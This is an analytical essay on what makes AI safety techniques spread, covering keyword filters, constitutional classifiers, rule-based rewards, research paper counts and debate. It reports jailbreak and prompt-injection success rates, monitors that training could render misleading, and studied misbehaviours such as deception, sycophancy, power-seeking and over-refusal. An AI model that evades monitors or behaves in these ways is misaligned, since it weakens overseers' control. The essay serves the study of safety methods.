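The DeepMind researcher says that leading developers would use internals in training only for major gains and with serious political will, because changing their heavily optimised infrastructure would be "such a massive pain". The researcher says that in current practice, training on behaviour is considered fine, training on reasoning is considered bad, and "no one can be bothered with the internals". These remarks are the most direct support for the fit hypothesis in the discussion, because someone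 inside a leading company is saying that inconvenience keeps a technique out of use.

A commenter asked why developers couldn't run the probe on each answer and add its score to the reward. The researcher agreed that this would be only "fairly annoying". A developer would have to either run the probe while the model writes, which requires changing the software that generates the answers, or pass the finished text through the model again to recover the activations, which takes extra computation. Training runs are also delicate and expensive to break, so the teams that run them have good reason to resist added complexity.

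Another commenter thought the change would take "at most a few days" and carry little risk, since a probe uses almost no memory or computation. They also didn't think retraining the probe regularly would be very hard. A third believed developers already add many kinds of feedback to the later stages of training, so they would probably manage one more.

Some of this disagreement is about what the change involves. "Massive pain" referred to a whole family of methods, including ones that send gradients through a probe or alter activations during training. The estimate of a few days was for the simplest version, which only adds a number to the reward. That version may be even easier than it sounds, because developers have used reward models for years, and a participant pointed out that a typical reward model is already much like a probe on the last layer of a language model. Goodfire's frozen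 copy with a probe attached also closely resembles a reward model.

Both estimates are opinions, and neither is backed by a record of anyone making the change. The researcher knows at least one leading company's systems, but was also trying to persuade critics that research on internals posed no immediate danger, and that argument is stronger if the change is hard to make. The commenter doesn't say whether the estimate includes testing the change in a full-scale training run, which could easily take longer than writing the code. Kramár and colleagues provide better evidence of engineering obstacles at Google, because they left long prompts out of much of their probe training, partly to avoid the extra infrastructure. But that infrastructure was for training the probe itself, and their work also shows that Google already has software for reading Gemini's activations.

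If the simple version takes a few days to implement, the effort involved can't be the main reason developers don't use it. A company that spends millions of dollars on a training run would not be put off by a week of an engineer's time if it expected a substantially safer or more capable model. More likely, nobody has shown a large enough benefit in a leading model, or developers want to keep their probes as held-out checks. The fit hypothesis is more plausible for the more complicated methods if they require a rebuilt pipeline, although nobody has yet shown that they work better than what developers already use.

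The commenter who defended held-out checks expects developers to adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it leads models to hide things. The DeepMind researcher thinks outsiders could easily test for this, and would also want to know whether the damaged tool had been doing anything important. That was easier to show for reasoning monitors, because anyone can read a chain of thought and see why it is worth protecting.

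## Rule-based filters in deployed systems

Training can't alter a hand-written rule, though it can make a learned monitor misleading. A filter that blocks any answer containing "12 Elm Street" will do so whatever happens to the model's weights. Learned classifiers took over most spam filtering about twenty years ago, but the companies behind today's chatbots still use fixed rules for some jobs. Such rules have the poorest fit with gradient training, so they should have vanished from AI products if fit decides which techniques survive.

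### Spam filters

In the late 1990s, email programs caught spam mostly with hand-written patterns. Microsoft Outlook 2000 had 58 of them. One matched messages containing ",000", "!!" and "$". It would catch "Earn $5,000 a week!!" but also a friend's "We raised $12,000 for the school!!", and it would miss "Make five grand a week from home".

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested the 58 patterns on 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones that one of the researchers had received. The patterns missed 226 of the spam messages (47%) and blocked 13 of the legitimate ones (2.1%).

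The researchers compared the patterns with a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from labelled examples how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The user can set how high the estimated probability of spam must be before the classifier blocks a message. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
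| Outlook's 58 patterns | 226 (47%) | 13 (2.1%) |
| Learned filter, more than 50% sure | 77 (16%) | 21 (3.4%) |
| Learned filter, more than 90% sure | 116 (24%) | 6 (1.0%) |
| Learned filter, more than 99.9% sure | 255 (53%) | 3 (0.5%) |

At the 90% setting, the learned filter made fewer errors of both kinds. The comparison was a little uneven, because the learned filter had trained on this person's own mail while Microsoft had written its patterns for everybody. Patterns work best when someone tunes them for each user, but few users have the time or skill to do that. Neither filter was good enough to delete mail without the user checking it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues calculated that if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as receiving a spam message, the user is better off with no filter.

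The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam-filtering rules before he tried a filter that learned from examples. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) recalled that the first rules worked very well. Blocking every message with the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false alarms. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

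His learned filter gave each word a probability and combined the 15 most telling ones. In his mail, "madam" indicated a 99% chance of spam and "shortest" only about 5%. A message with just these two words would score

(0.99 × 0.047) ÷ (0.99 × 0.047 + 0.01 × 0.953) = 83%,

which is below his cutoff of 90%, so it would get through. A list of blocked words has no way to count evidence that a message is innocent. Graham reported that the learned filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, although he had tested it only on his own messages.

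Two research groups had already published learned spam filters in 1998. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham wondered why everyone wasn't using them, and found that the better one caught only 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. His account suggests that adoption depended more on effectiveness than on compatibility with gradient training. These filters also learned by counting words, without gradient steps, so their success over rule-based filters shows the advantage of learning from examples but is little evidence about gradient training in particular. Learned filters were also easier to maintain, because every message a user marked as spam became a training example, while someone had to rewrite rule-based filters by hand whenever spammers changed their wording.

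Gmail still used rules in 2019, alongside learned models. In *Spam does not bring us joy*, Kumaran (2019) announced that Gmail's learned models and other protections together blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Kumaran, a Google product manager, told VentureBeat that the other protections included rules, and that newer neural networks were good at catching some of the spam that remained. The new models blocked an extra 100 million messages a day, about 0.7% of the 14.4 billion a day (10 million a minute) that Google had earlier reported blocking. Google has not said how much of the rest the rules caught.

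### Offensive language

Word lists do worse when the meaning of a word depends heavily on who is using it. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Thomas Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a hate speech list and had several people read each one. Only about 5% of the tweets were hate speech according to most of their readers, and the rest were mainly rude. A classifier trained on these judgements was right about 44% of the time when it labelled a tweet as hate speech, and it found 61% of the hateful tweets. Its precision was much better than the list's 5%, but the result was still poor. Because every tweet contained a listed word, the study can't show how much hate speech the list would have missed.

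False alarms are an even bigger problem for a chatbot, because few of its users ask for anything harmful. If 1,000 of every million requests were harmful, a word list with the error rates of Outlook's patterns would catch 530 of them and block about 21,000 harmless requests, or about 40 false alarms for every harmful request caught. That is too many for a popular product, whether or not the filter fits the company's training pipeline.

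### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Fixed rules are more useful when a company knows exactly which words it wants to block. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the chatbot displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Willison (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An article in the AI Incident Database traced the problem to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user saw it.

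At least two of these people had complained that ChatGPT made up damaging claims about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court. According to 404 Media, Turley, a law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and a newspaper article to support it. In a statement quoted by Mind Matters, OpenAI confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer" and said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

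Further training might have made false claims about Hood rarer, but it could not have guaranteed that they would stop. A filter on his name could guarantee this for answers that contained the name, but it would not have caught a false claim about "the mayor" that didn't name him. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else called Brian Hood.

The filter affected only the ChatGPT apps. Programmers who used the same models through OpenAI's API, its service for other companies' software, could still get responses containing any of the six names. OpenAI could therefore apply the rule to one product and not another, which would be difficult with behavior trained into the weights. The filter's poor fit with training was an advantage here, because the company needed something it could add or remove without changing the model.

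### Filters that customers cannot switch off

Businesses that build on Google's Gemini models get several layers of filtering. According to Google Cloud, customers cannot change one layer, which is separate from the model and protects against child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted text. They can adjust other filters, for example to block hateful or dangerous content only when it is highly likely to be harmful, and can block particular keywords with a separate data protection service.

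The fixed layer enforces a fixed policy, but it may not use fixed rules to do so. Google does not explain whether it matches patterns, compares text with known works or runs a learned classifier. This is a common difficulty in tracing what became of hand-written rules, since a company can announce a filter without disclosing what kind it is.

Companies also publish few error rates. Google warns that its adjustable filters may block harmless content or miss harmful content, and that keyword filters can block too much, but it does not say how often. Outsiders can't always measure the rates themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) points out that some commercial services return a verdict without the underlying probability, which researchers need to calculate standard measures of accuracy.

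A filter's presence is therefore weak evidence that it works. Even a good result on single attempts can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who get ten tries at planting malicious instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stops 93% of individual attempts would produce this result, since 0.93^10 is about 0.5.

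### Fingerprints of known images

Companies that look for known child abuse images also rely on exact procedures. They compare fingerprints of the pictures rather than the files themselves, because a small change to a picture, such as resizing it slightly, changes the file completely but leaves the fingerprint almost the same.

A simple fingerprinting method shrinks a picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, giving 64 digits. Two copies of the same photograph might differ in 2 or 3 digits, while two unrelated photographs would differ in about half. A system might flag any upload whose fingerprint differs from that of a known image in no more than 5 digits. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, uses a more elaborate fingerprint that is harder to defeat by editing.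 Child protection organisations maintain the lists of known fingerprints, so a company can check uploads without keeping any of the illegal pictures.

Fingerprint matching has lasted partly because somebody has already judged each picture on the list. The program therefore does not have to decide what a picture shows, and a match is strong evidence. The law is another reason. François and colleagues list rules on child abuse material and copyright among those that can require developers to control their systems' inputs and outputs.

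Fingerprint matching cannot detect a new image, and AI systems can produce unlimited numbers of them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified versions of freely downloadable image generators have become the most common tools for making such material with AI. Companies therefore also need learned classifiers, but a reliable list of known images remains just as useful.

### Checking answers with logic

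Amazon sells a more ambitious rule-based system, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. Amazon announced it in December 2024 and made it generally available in August 2025.

Suppose a policy grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for the company for at least 12 months. A language model first translates the policy into logic:

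eligible if and only if (full-time and months ≥ 12)

Someone at the company should then check the translation. Later, an employee tells the chatbot that they work full-time and joined eight months ago, and it replies that they qualify for leave. A language model turns this exchange into three statements: full-time is true, months = 8, and eligible is true. A logic program finds that the three statements can't all be true under the policy, so the system can reject or correct the answer.

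Only the last step is a proof, so the two translations before it can introduce errors. If the employee wrote "I started last spring", the language model would have to work out the number of months, and the logic program would use that number without checking it. Amazon advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%", which is the best case and leaves room for translation errors.

This method formally verifies a single answer. It avoids the main obstacle to verifying a language model's behaviour, the lack of a specification, because the company has already written one. It therefore works only in areas with clear written policies, such as employee benefits or insurance. Hand-written expert systems lasted longest in the same sort of work.

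### China's keyword libraries

The best evidence that law can preserve a method comes from China. The current national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which providers should update at least weekly. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and criminal risks, such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. The category minimums total only 2,500, so providers have a lot of freedom in choosing the rest.

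The 10,000 keywords appear in an appendix marked "for reference", and the standard as a whole is recommended, not mandatory, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes in its guide to the Chinese rules. People often call the keywords a legal requirement, which overstates their status. An earlier version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the keyword library in the main text. A draft of a companion standard on training data, also translated by CSET, included keyword libraries in an appendix that counts as part of the requirements.

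The main text of the current standard still uses "shall" in two provisions that mention keywords. Providers shall use keywords, classification models and other means to detect illegal or unhealthy input from users. For models that run on a phone or another device, providers shall review the output with technologies such as keyword libraries, and update the libraries regularly when the device is online. The second rule may exist partly because a keyword list takes up almost no memory and can work without a connection.

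The Standardization Administration of China states that this recommended standard supports the registration and testing of AI services that can shape public opinion. A company that needs official approval therefore has a good reason to follow even the parts marked "for reference".

Providers can't satisfy the standard with keyword filters alone. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks before any filter processes them. In the reference tests, the model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. To meet these targets, a developer has to train the model. The Chinese approach therefore requires both a technique that fits the training pipeline and one that doesn't.

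The standard's effect is unclear. Chinese internet companies filtered keywords long before chatbots existed, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped draft the text, so it may partly describe their existing practice. CSET, in the introduction to its translation, questions whether the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. A count of the keyword filters in use before and after November 2025 would help settle this, but none seems to be public. Even so, law explains the survival of a 10,000-word list much better than pipeline fit does.

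### Constitutional AI

Developers can also keep a rule's content but give up its fixed form. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described how to train a model on a "constitution", a short list of written principles chosen by Anthropic's researchers. Under one such principle, the model might have to choose the answer least likely to help someone break the law.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. If somebody asks for a neighbour's wi-fi password, the model might first explain how to get it, then point out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and then rewrite the answer as a refusal. Developers then train the model on the revised answers.

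The second stage replaces the human ratings of harmfulness in RLHF with a language model's choices. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a language model picks the one that better follows a principle. Training otherwise works as in ordinary RLHF. In Anthropic's tests, people found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm. It was also less evasive, and tended to explain its objections instead of just refusing.

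Anthropic still uses this approach. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude, which mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways and includes only a short list of absolute prohibitions. It is further than the earlier version from a list of rules that a program could check. Even the absolute prohibitions reach the model through training, so the model may still break them.

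### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's version keeps the rules more separate. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental". They also wrote rules about which combinations are best for each type of request. For example, a refusal to help with a crime should be brief and polite, while a reply to someone thinking about self-harm should be sympathetic.

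During training, a language model estimates the probability that each of several statements about an answer is true, and a formula computes a weighted sum of these probabilities. For example, if a user asks for a private person's address, the weights might be +2 for refusing, −1 for being judgemental and −5 for revealing the address (these numbers are invented).

| Answer | Refuses | Judgemental | Reveals the address | Rule score |
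|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't share that." | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.9 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.65 |
| Gives the address | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 − 0.05 − 4.5 = −4.51 |

OpenAI adds the rule score to the score from an ordinary reward model that measures helpfulness. If that model gives the refusal 1 and the address 3, the totals are 2.65 and −1.51, so training favours the refusal. The researchers fit the weights to examples of better and worse answers rather than choosing them by hand.

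Mu and colleagues gave each model a single score for how well it avoided both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. A model that was always safe but refused 15% of harmless requests would score about 92. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, and the one trained with human feedback scored 91.7. OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4. The idea has since spread well beyond safety, and developers now often have a language model grade answers against written criteria during reinforcement learning.

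Both methods support the fit hypothesis in one respect, because companies worked to put written rules into a form that gradient training can use. But the companies also had another good reason to do this, which is that a text pattern can't recognise a judgemental tone. The methods therefore did not replace a better fixed filter.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers turn a written rule into training data for a separate monitor. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

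Anthropic's staff first write a constitution that lists forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers on all these subjects. Other programs translate and reword the examples, or disguise them as known types of jailbreak. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and train small language models on the whole collection to act as classifiers. The examples on permitted subjects teach the classifiers not to block every mention of chemistry.

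One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it, and estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate for ordinary requests to Claude rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more computation. In a separate test of an earlier prototype, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000, and failed. That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use.

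Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation required in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their final design uses a linear probe, much like the probes in Gemini, to score the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

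| Design | Cost of computation (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

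The cost saving is certain, but the safety improvement is less so. At the earlier design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers' skill and the rewards also varied between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

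These results come from Anthropic, which built the system, but they are far more detailed than most companies' disclosures about their filters. They are also some evidence against a strong version of the fit hypothesis. Anthropic already had constitutional AI, which puts written principles directly into Claude's training, yet it still built a monitor outside the model. It accepted a substantial running cost in the first version, then worked to reduce it. Anthropic was able to turn rules into something learned without making them a training signal for the main model.

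### From a fixed rule to a learned tendency

A working filter that blocks the exact words "Brian Hood" will block them every time. If a developer instead trains the model to avoid the name, and the model still produces it once in 10,000 relevant conversations, the name would appear about 100 times in a million such conversations. The developer could estimate this rate from tests but could not prove that it was zero, and the rate might change with the next round of training.

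A fixed rule is reliable only for the words on its list. A developer who wants to prevent help with chemical weapons can't list every dangerous sentence, so a classifier that stops 95% of attempts may be far better than a filter that catches every listed word but misses dangerous requests that don't use them. But when the target is a particular name or a known image, a list can describe it almost exactly, and a learned replacement would give up certainty for very little benefit.

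Converting a rule into training data also makes it slower to change. After editing a constitution, Anthropic has to generate new examples, retrain the classifiers and check that they still allow ordinary chemistry questions.

Some developers avoid the retraining by giving a language model the written policy every time it checks something. Google offers this to customers as "Gemini as a filter", and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models for the same purpose, in October 2025. Customers can change the policy immediately, although the model may still misread it. Anthropic also tried classifiers that worked from instructions before it trained its own. It preferred trained classifiers because they can be much cheaper to run, and because its researchers could correct each weakness they found by adding training examples.

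## Records of what researchers study and what developers adopt

AI companies filter chatbots' inputs and outputs on a large scale, but researchers publish very little about it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only four dealt with moderation and filtering. This scarcity of papers could be mistaken for a sign that developers have abandoned filters.

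Paper counts show which techniques are getting the research that might improve them, but they are a poor guide to what developers use.

### What three AI companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if one of these companies had put it on its website or employed its first author, and if it could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers and assigned each to the research area it matched best.

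They also asked what a company would gain from research in each area. The research might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Main incentives for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | More helpful products, fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracting technical staff, complying with possible rules on explaining AI decisions |
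| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Selling AI for high-stakes uses, avoiding public failures |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Satisfying regulators, showing that products are safe |
| Power-seeking, honesty, unlearning and deliberately flawed models | 9 | Mixed, strongest for honesty |
| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 | Few in the short term |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate well, but unclear blame when they fail |
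| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Being able to use such models at all |

The largest area fits gradient training best, but it also has the clearest commercial benefit, so its size doesn't show which of the two mattered. Interpretability and testing are more informative because most of this work examines a model without changing its weights, yet they account for 28 of the 80 papers (35%). Fit with training can't explain why companies study them so much. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability research helps with hiring, or that the amount of it reflects the particular history of Anthropic, which produced most of it.

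Regulation could explain some of the testing. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models, and Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may want to develop their own tests. A company knows technical details that outsiders don't, but it has a reason to design tests that look strict but are easy to pass.

Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would do more work on AI control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to, for example by having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its code. It supplies no training signal, and none of the 80 papers in the review was about it. Two years later, OpenAI was using much the same approach daily, with a chain of monitors watching its own AI agents.

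### Later and larger counts

Strauss and colleagues covered a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025, and also included Meta and Microsoft. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only about 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. They blame this on commercial incentives and a focus on extreme risks that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Both would draw researchers towards changing the model and away from the filters and monitoring around it.

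In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether safety research addresses racism. None of the safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

Of the 2,182 safety papers in the whole period, 35% were mainly about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% about alignment training. Another 113, about 5%, were about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to judge. Two papers were mainly about control and 18 about monitoring.

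These figures show that the most popular subject among researchers is one that mostly stays outside training. Fujimura's idea of "do-able" problems explains this better than pipeline fit does. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research doesn't need the largest models and is easy to publish, so it suits universities. In Silva's sample, 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. The figures do not show how the companies' research has changed since 2024, because Silva counted authors from everywhere and used different categories.

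Researchers may also have had no reliable way to choose the most effective technique. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability, to address "considerable uncertainty" about which would reduce risk most for the effort involved. Given that uncertainty, people can reasonably choose a problem because they know how to make progress on it.

### Work that companies do not publish

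Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private, and some goes unpublished because nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues explain that a safety technique can also make a model more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of how a model resists attacks would help attackers, so robustness research is probably more common than the ten papers reflect.

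How much companies withhold can also change. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may have published less for competitive reasons. If a technique disappears from the literature during such a period, developers may have dropped it or decided it was too valuable to share.

The counts contain errors. Strauss et al. and Silva both used language models to classify papers, mostly from titles and abstracts. When Silva's two models disagreed, a human reviewer sided with the main one in 96 of 131 cases. The classifications are accurate enough for broad comparisons, but a category counted as having two papers could easily have several more. Lists of research can also be wrong. A comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reported that three papers listed for one group had made-up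 titles.

### 1,601 methods from AI researchers

A contest with fixed rules avoids some of these problems, because everyone can see which methods competed and how well they did. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one whose contestants were all AI agents. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model and shared their results.

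The agents proposed 1,601 methods, of which 56% used supervised fine-tuning and another 28% used preference optimisation methods such as DPO. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on tests the agents had not seen. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, although the researchers could not improve their ideas after seeing the results.

The rules required each entry to be a program that trained the model and returned its new weights, so the results do not show that the agents compared every kind of oversight and preferred training. The agents could adjust a model's activations or the way it chooses words, but they could not enter a separate monitor, a list of blocked words or a procedure for human review. They also started from finished models, so they could not change the pretraining. A classifier running beside the model might have stopped more attacks than the winning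 entry, but the rules did not allow that comparison.

The rules also disadvantaged some methods that fit training very well. Few entries used reinforcement learning because each had about 30 minutes on one chip. Leading developers use it heavily, so its rarity here does not reflect poor quality.

The most common method was not always the most effective either. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the contest with tighter restrictions. They measured how much the best entry closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of that gap. When they could also train the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restriction on the training method they closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

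Earlier research strongly influenced what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known paper. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. This looks like the beginning of lock-in, but on two of the ten problems the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better. Human developers often don't get such clear feedback about oversight.

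Rules about side effects can also decide which method wins. In a larger version of the contest, agents tried to improve a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once. The highest safety score was 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected that entry because the model had started refusing more harmless requests. The best entry that passed scored 21.6. In the main contest, the equivalent check on general ability was loose. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, but they passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

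Convenience had a more direct influence when the researchers moved to a model close to a real product. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by writing training data, but did not let it invent new training methods because they wanted to keep each attempt cheap and fast. With about 2,400 examples, the early version still reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

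An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. If this kind of research becomes common, techniques that a program can train and score in half an hour may get far more attention than those that take months to test. Increasing returns would then favour them even if nobody had compared them with the alternatives.

### Designing for adoption

Some researchers design safety techniques to be easy for developers to use. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) advise that people who develop safety techniques "should aim to integrate their work into existing model training pipelines". They expect developers to be more likely to use techniques with a low safety tax, and they count difficulty of implementation as part of that tax.

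Their own technique follows this advice. They suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly from training text about AI systems that misbehave. So they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. A developer can use this technique by adding text to a dataset, without changing the training software.

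The models answered questions with one good and one bad option, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On topics the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after further training. These are simple multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how a more capable model would behave when it could act on its choices.

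The technique reduced average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues consider this drop minimal, but a company competing for first place on such tests might disagree.

They also tried the opposite technique, removing text about AI from the training data. This takes more work, because someone has to find and replace the unwanted documents, and it lowered the rate of bad choices only to 31%. Because the more convenient technique was also the more effective one, the comparison can't show which advantage would matter more if they conflicted.

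Their advice is evidence of what researchers believe about adoption, not of how developers choose techniques. But the belief could itself discourage researchers from developing techniques that would require a new pipeline.

### What HTTPS and software signing had in common

HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, is an internet security measure that became common without any connection to machine learning. To use it, a website needs a certificate that proves its identity, and getting one used to take money and effort. The service Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easy to get.

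Software signing lets users check that nobody has altered a program since its developer released it. Interest in it grew after 2020, when attackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. A tool called Sigstore then turned signing from a laborious process into one extra step.

Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, identify easy tools as a strong common link between the two cases, but accept that other factors contributed. For example, browsers also put pressure on website owners when they began to warn visitors about sites without HTTPS. Easy tools may work best when people already have a reason to want the protection.

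Both examples support the milder claim that convenience helps a technique spread, but not the claim that a protective measure has to be part of the process that makes the main product. A website owner can add HTTPS without redesigning the site, much as an AI developer can put a filter in front of a model. Good tools for connecting outside monitors might therefore increase their adoption as much as turning them into training signals would.

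Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that AI may be different from products where developers could add encryption or signing more or less independently of the main features. Improving an AI model's abilities can affect its safety, and making it safer can limit its abilities. This objection applies most strongly to techniques that change the model. A separate monitor leaves the model's abilities intact, though it can still delay answers or block harmless requests.

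### Debate

Like certified training, AI debate supplies a training signal but has not become standard. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a 200-page contract lets a tenant leave early. One AI system argues that it does, and quotes clause 12. Its opponent replies that clause 87 cancels clause 12 for the first two years. The judge only has to read those two clauses. In training, the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, so both learn to find mistakes in the other's argument. Researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one. But if a confident style or a complicated argument can fool the judge, training will reward that instead.

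In two experiments in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It again helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone. The second result matters because people supervising a very capable model may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

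Neither experiment used debate to train the debaters' weights. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues did so the same year and found that judges became more accurate when they watched models trained to win. Research has continued since then. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and includes a 2025 sketch based on debate by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving.

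Debate also takes a lot of computation and reading time. If each of the two sides speaks three times and uses 300 tokens each time, the models write 1,800 tokens, six times as many as in a single 300-token answer. A person would need about five minutes to read it all, and roughly 9,000 hours to read 100,000 debates. A language model could judge most of them instead, but developers would then have to find out whether it could be fooled.

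### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a person and an AI system that the person trusts. To assess a long scientific report, for example, the person might give each chapter to a different copy of the system, ask other copies to check the calculations, and combine their answers. The person and the copies together should do better than either alone. Developers then train a new model to imitate the team, give copies of that model to the person, and repeat the process with harder tasks.

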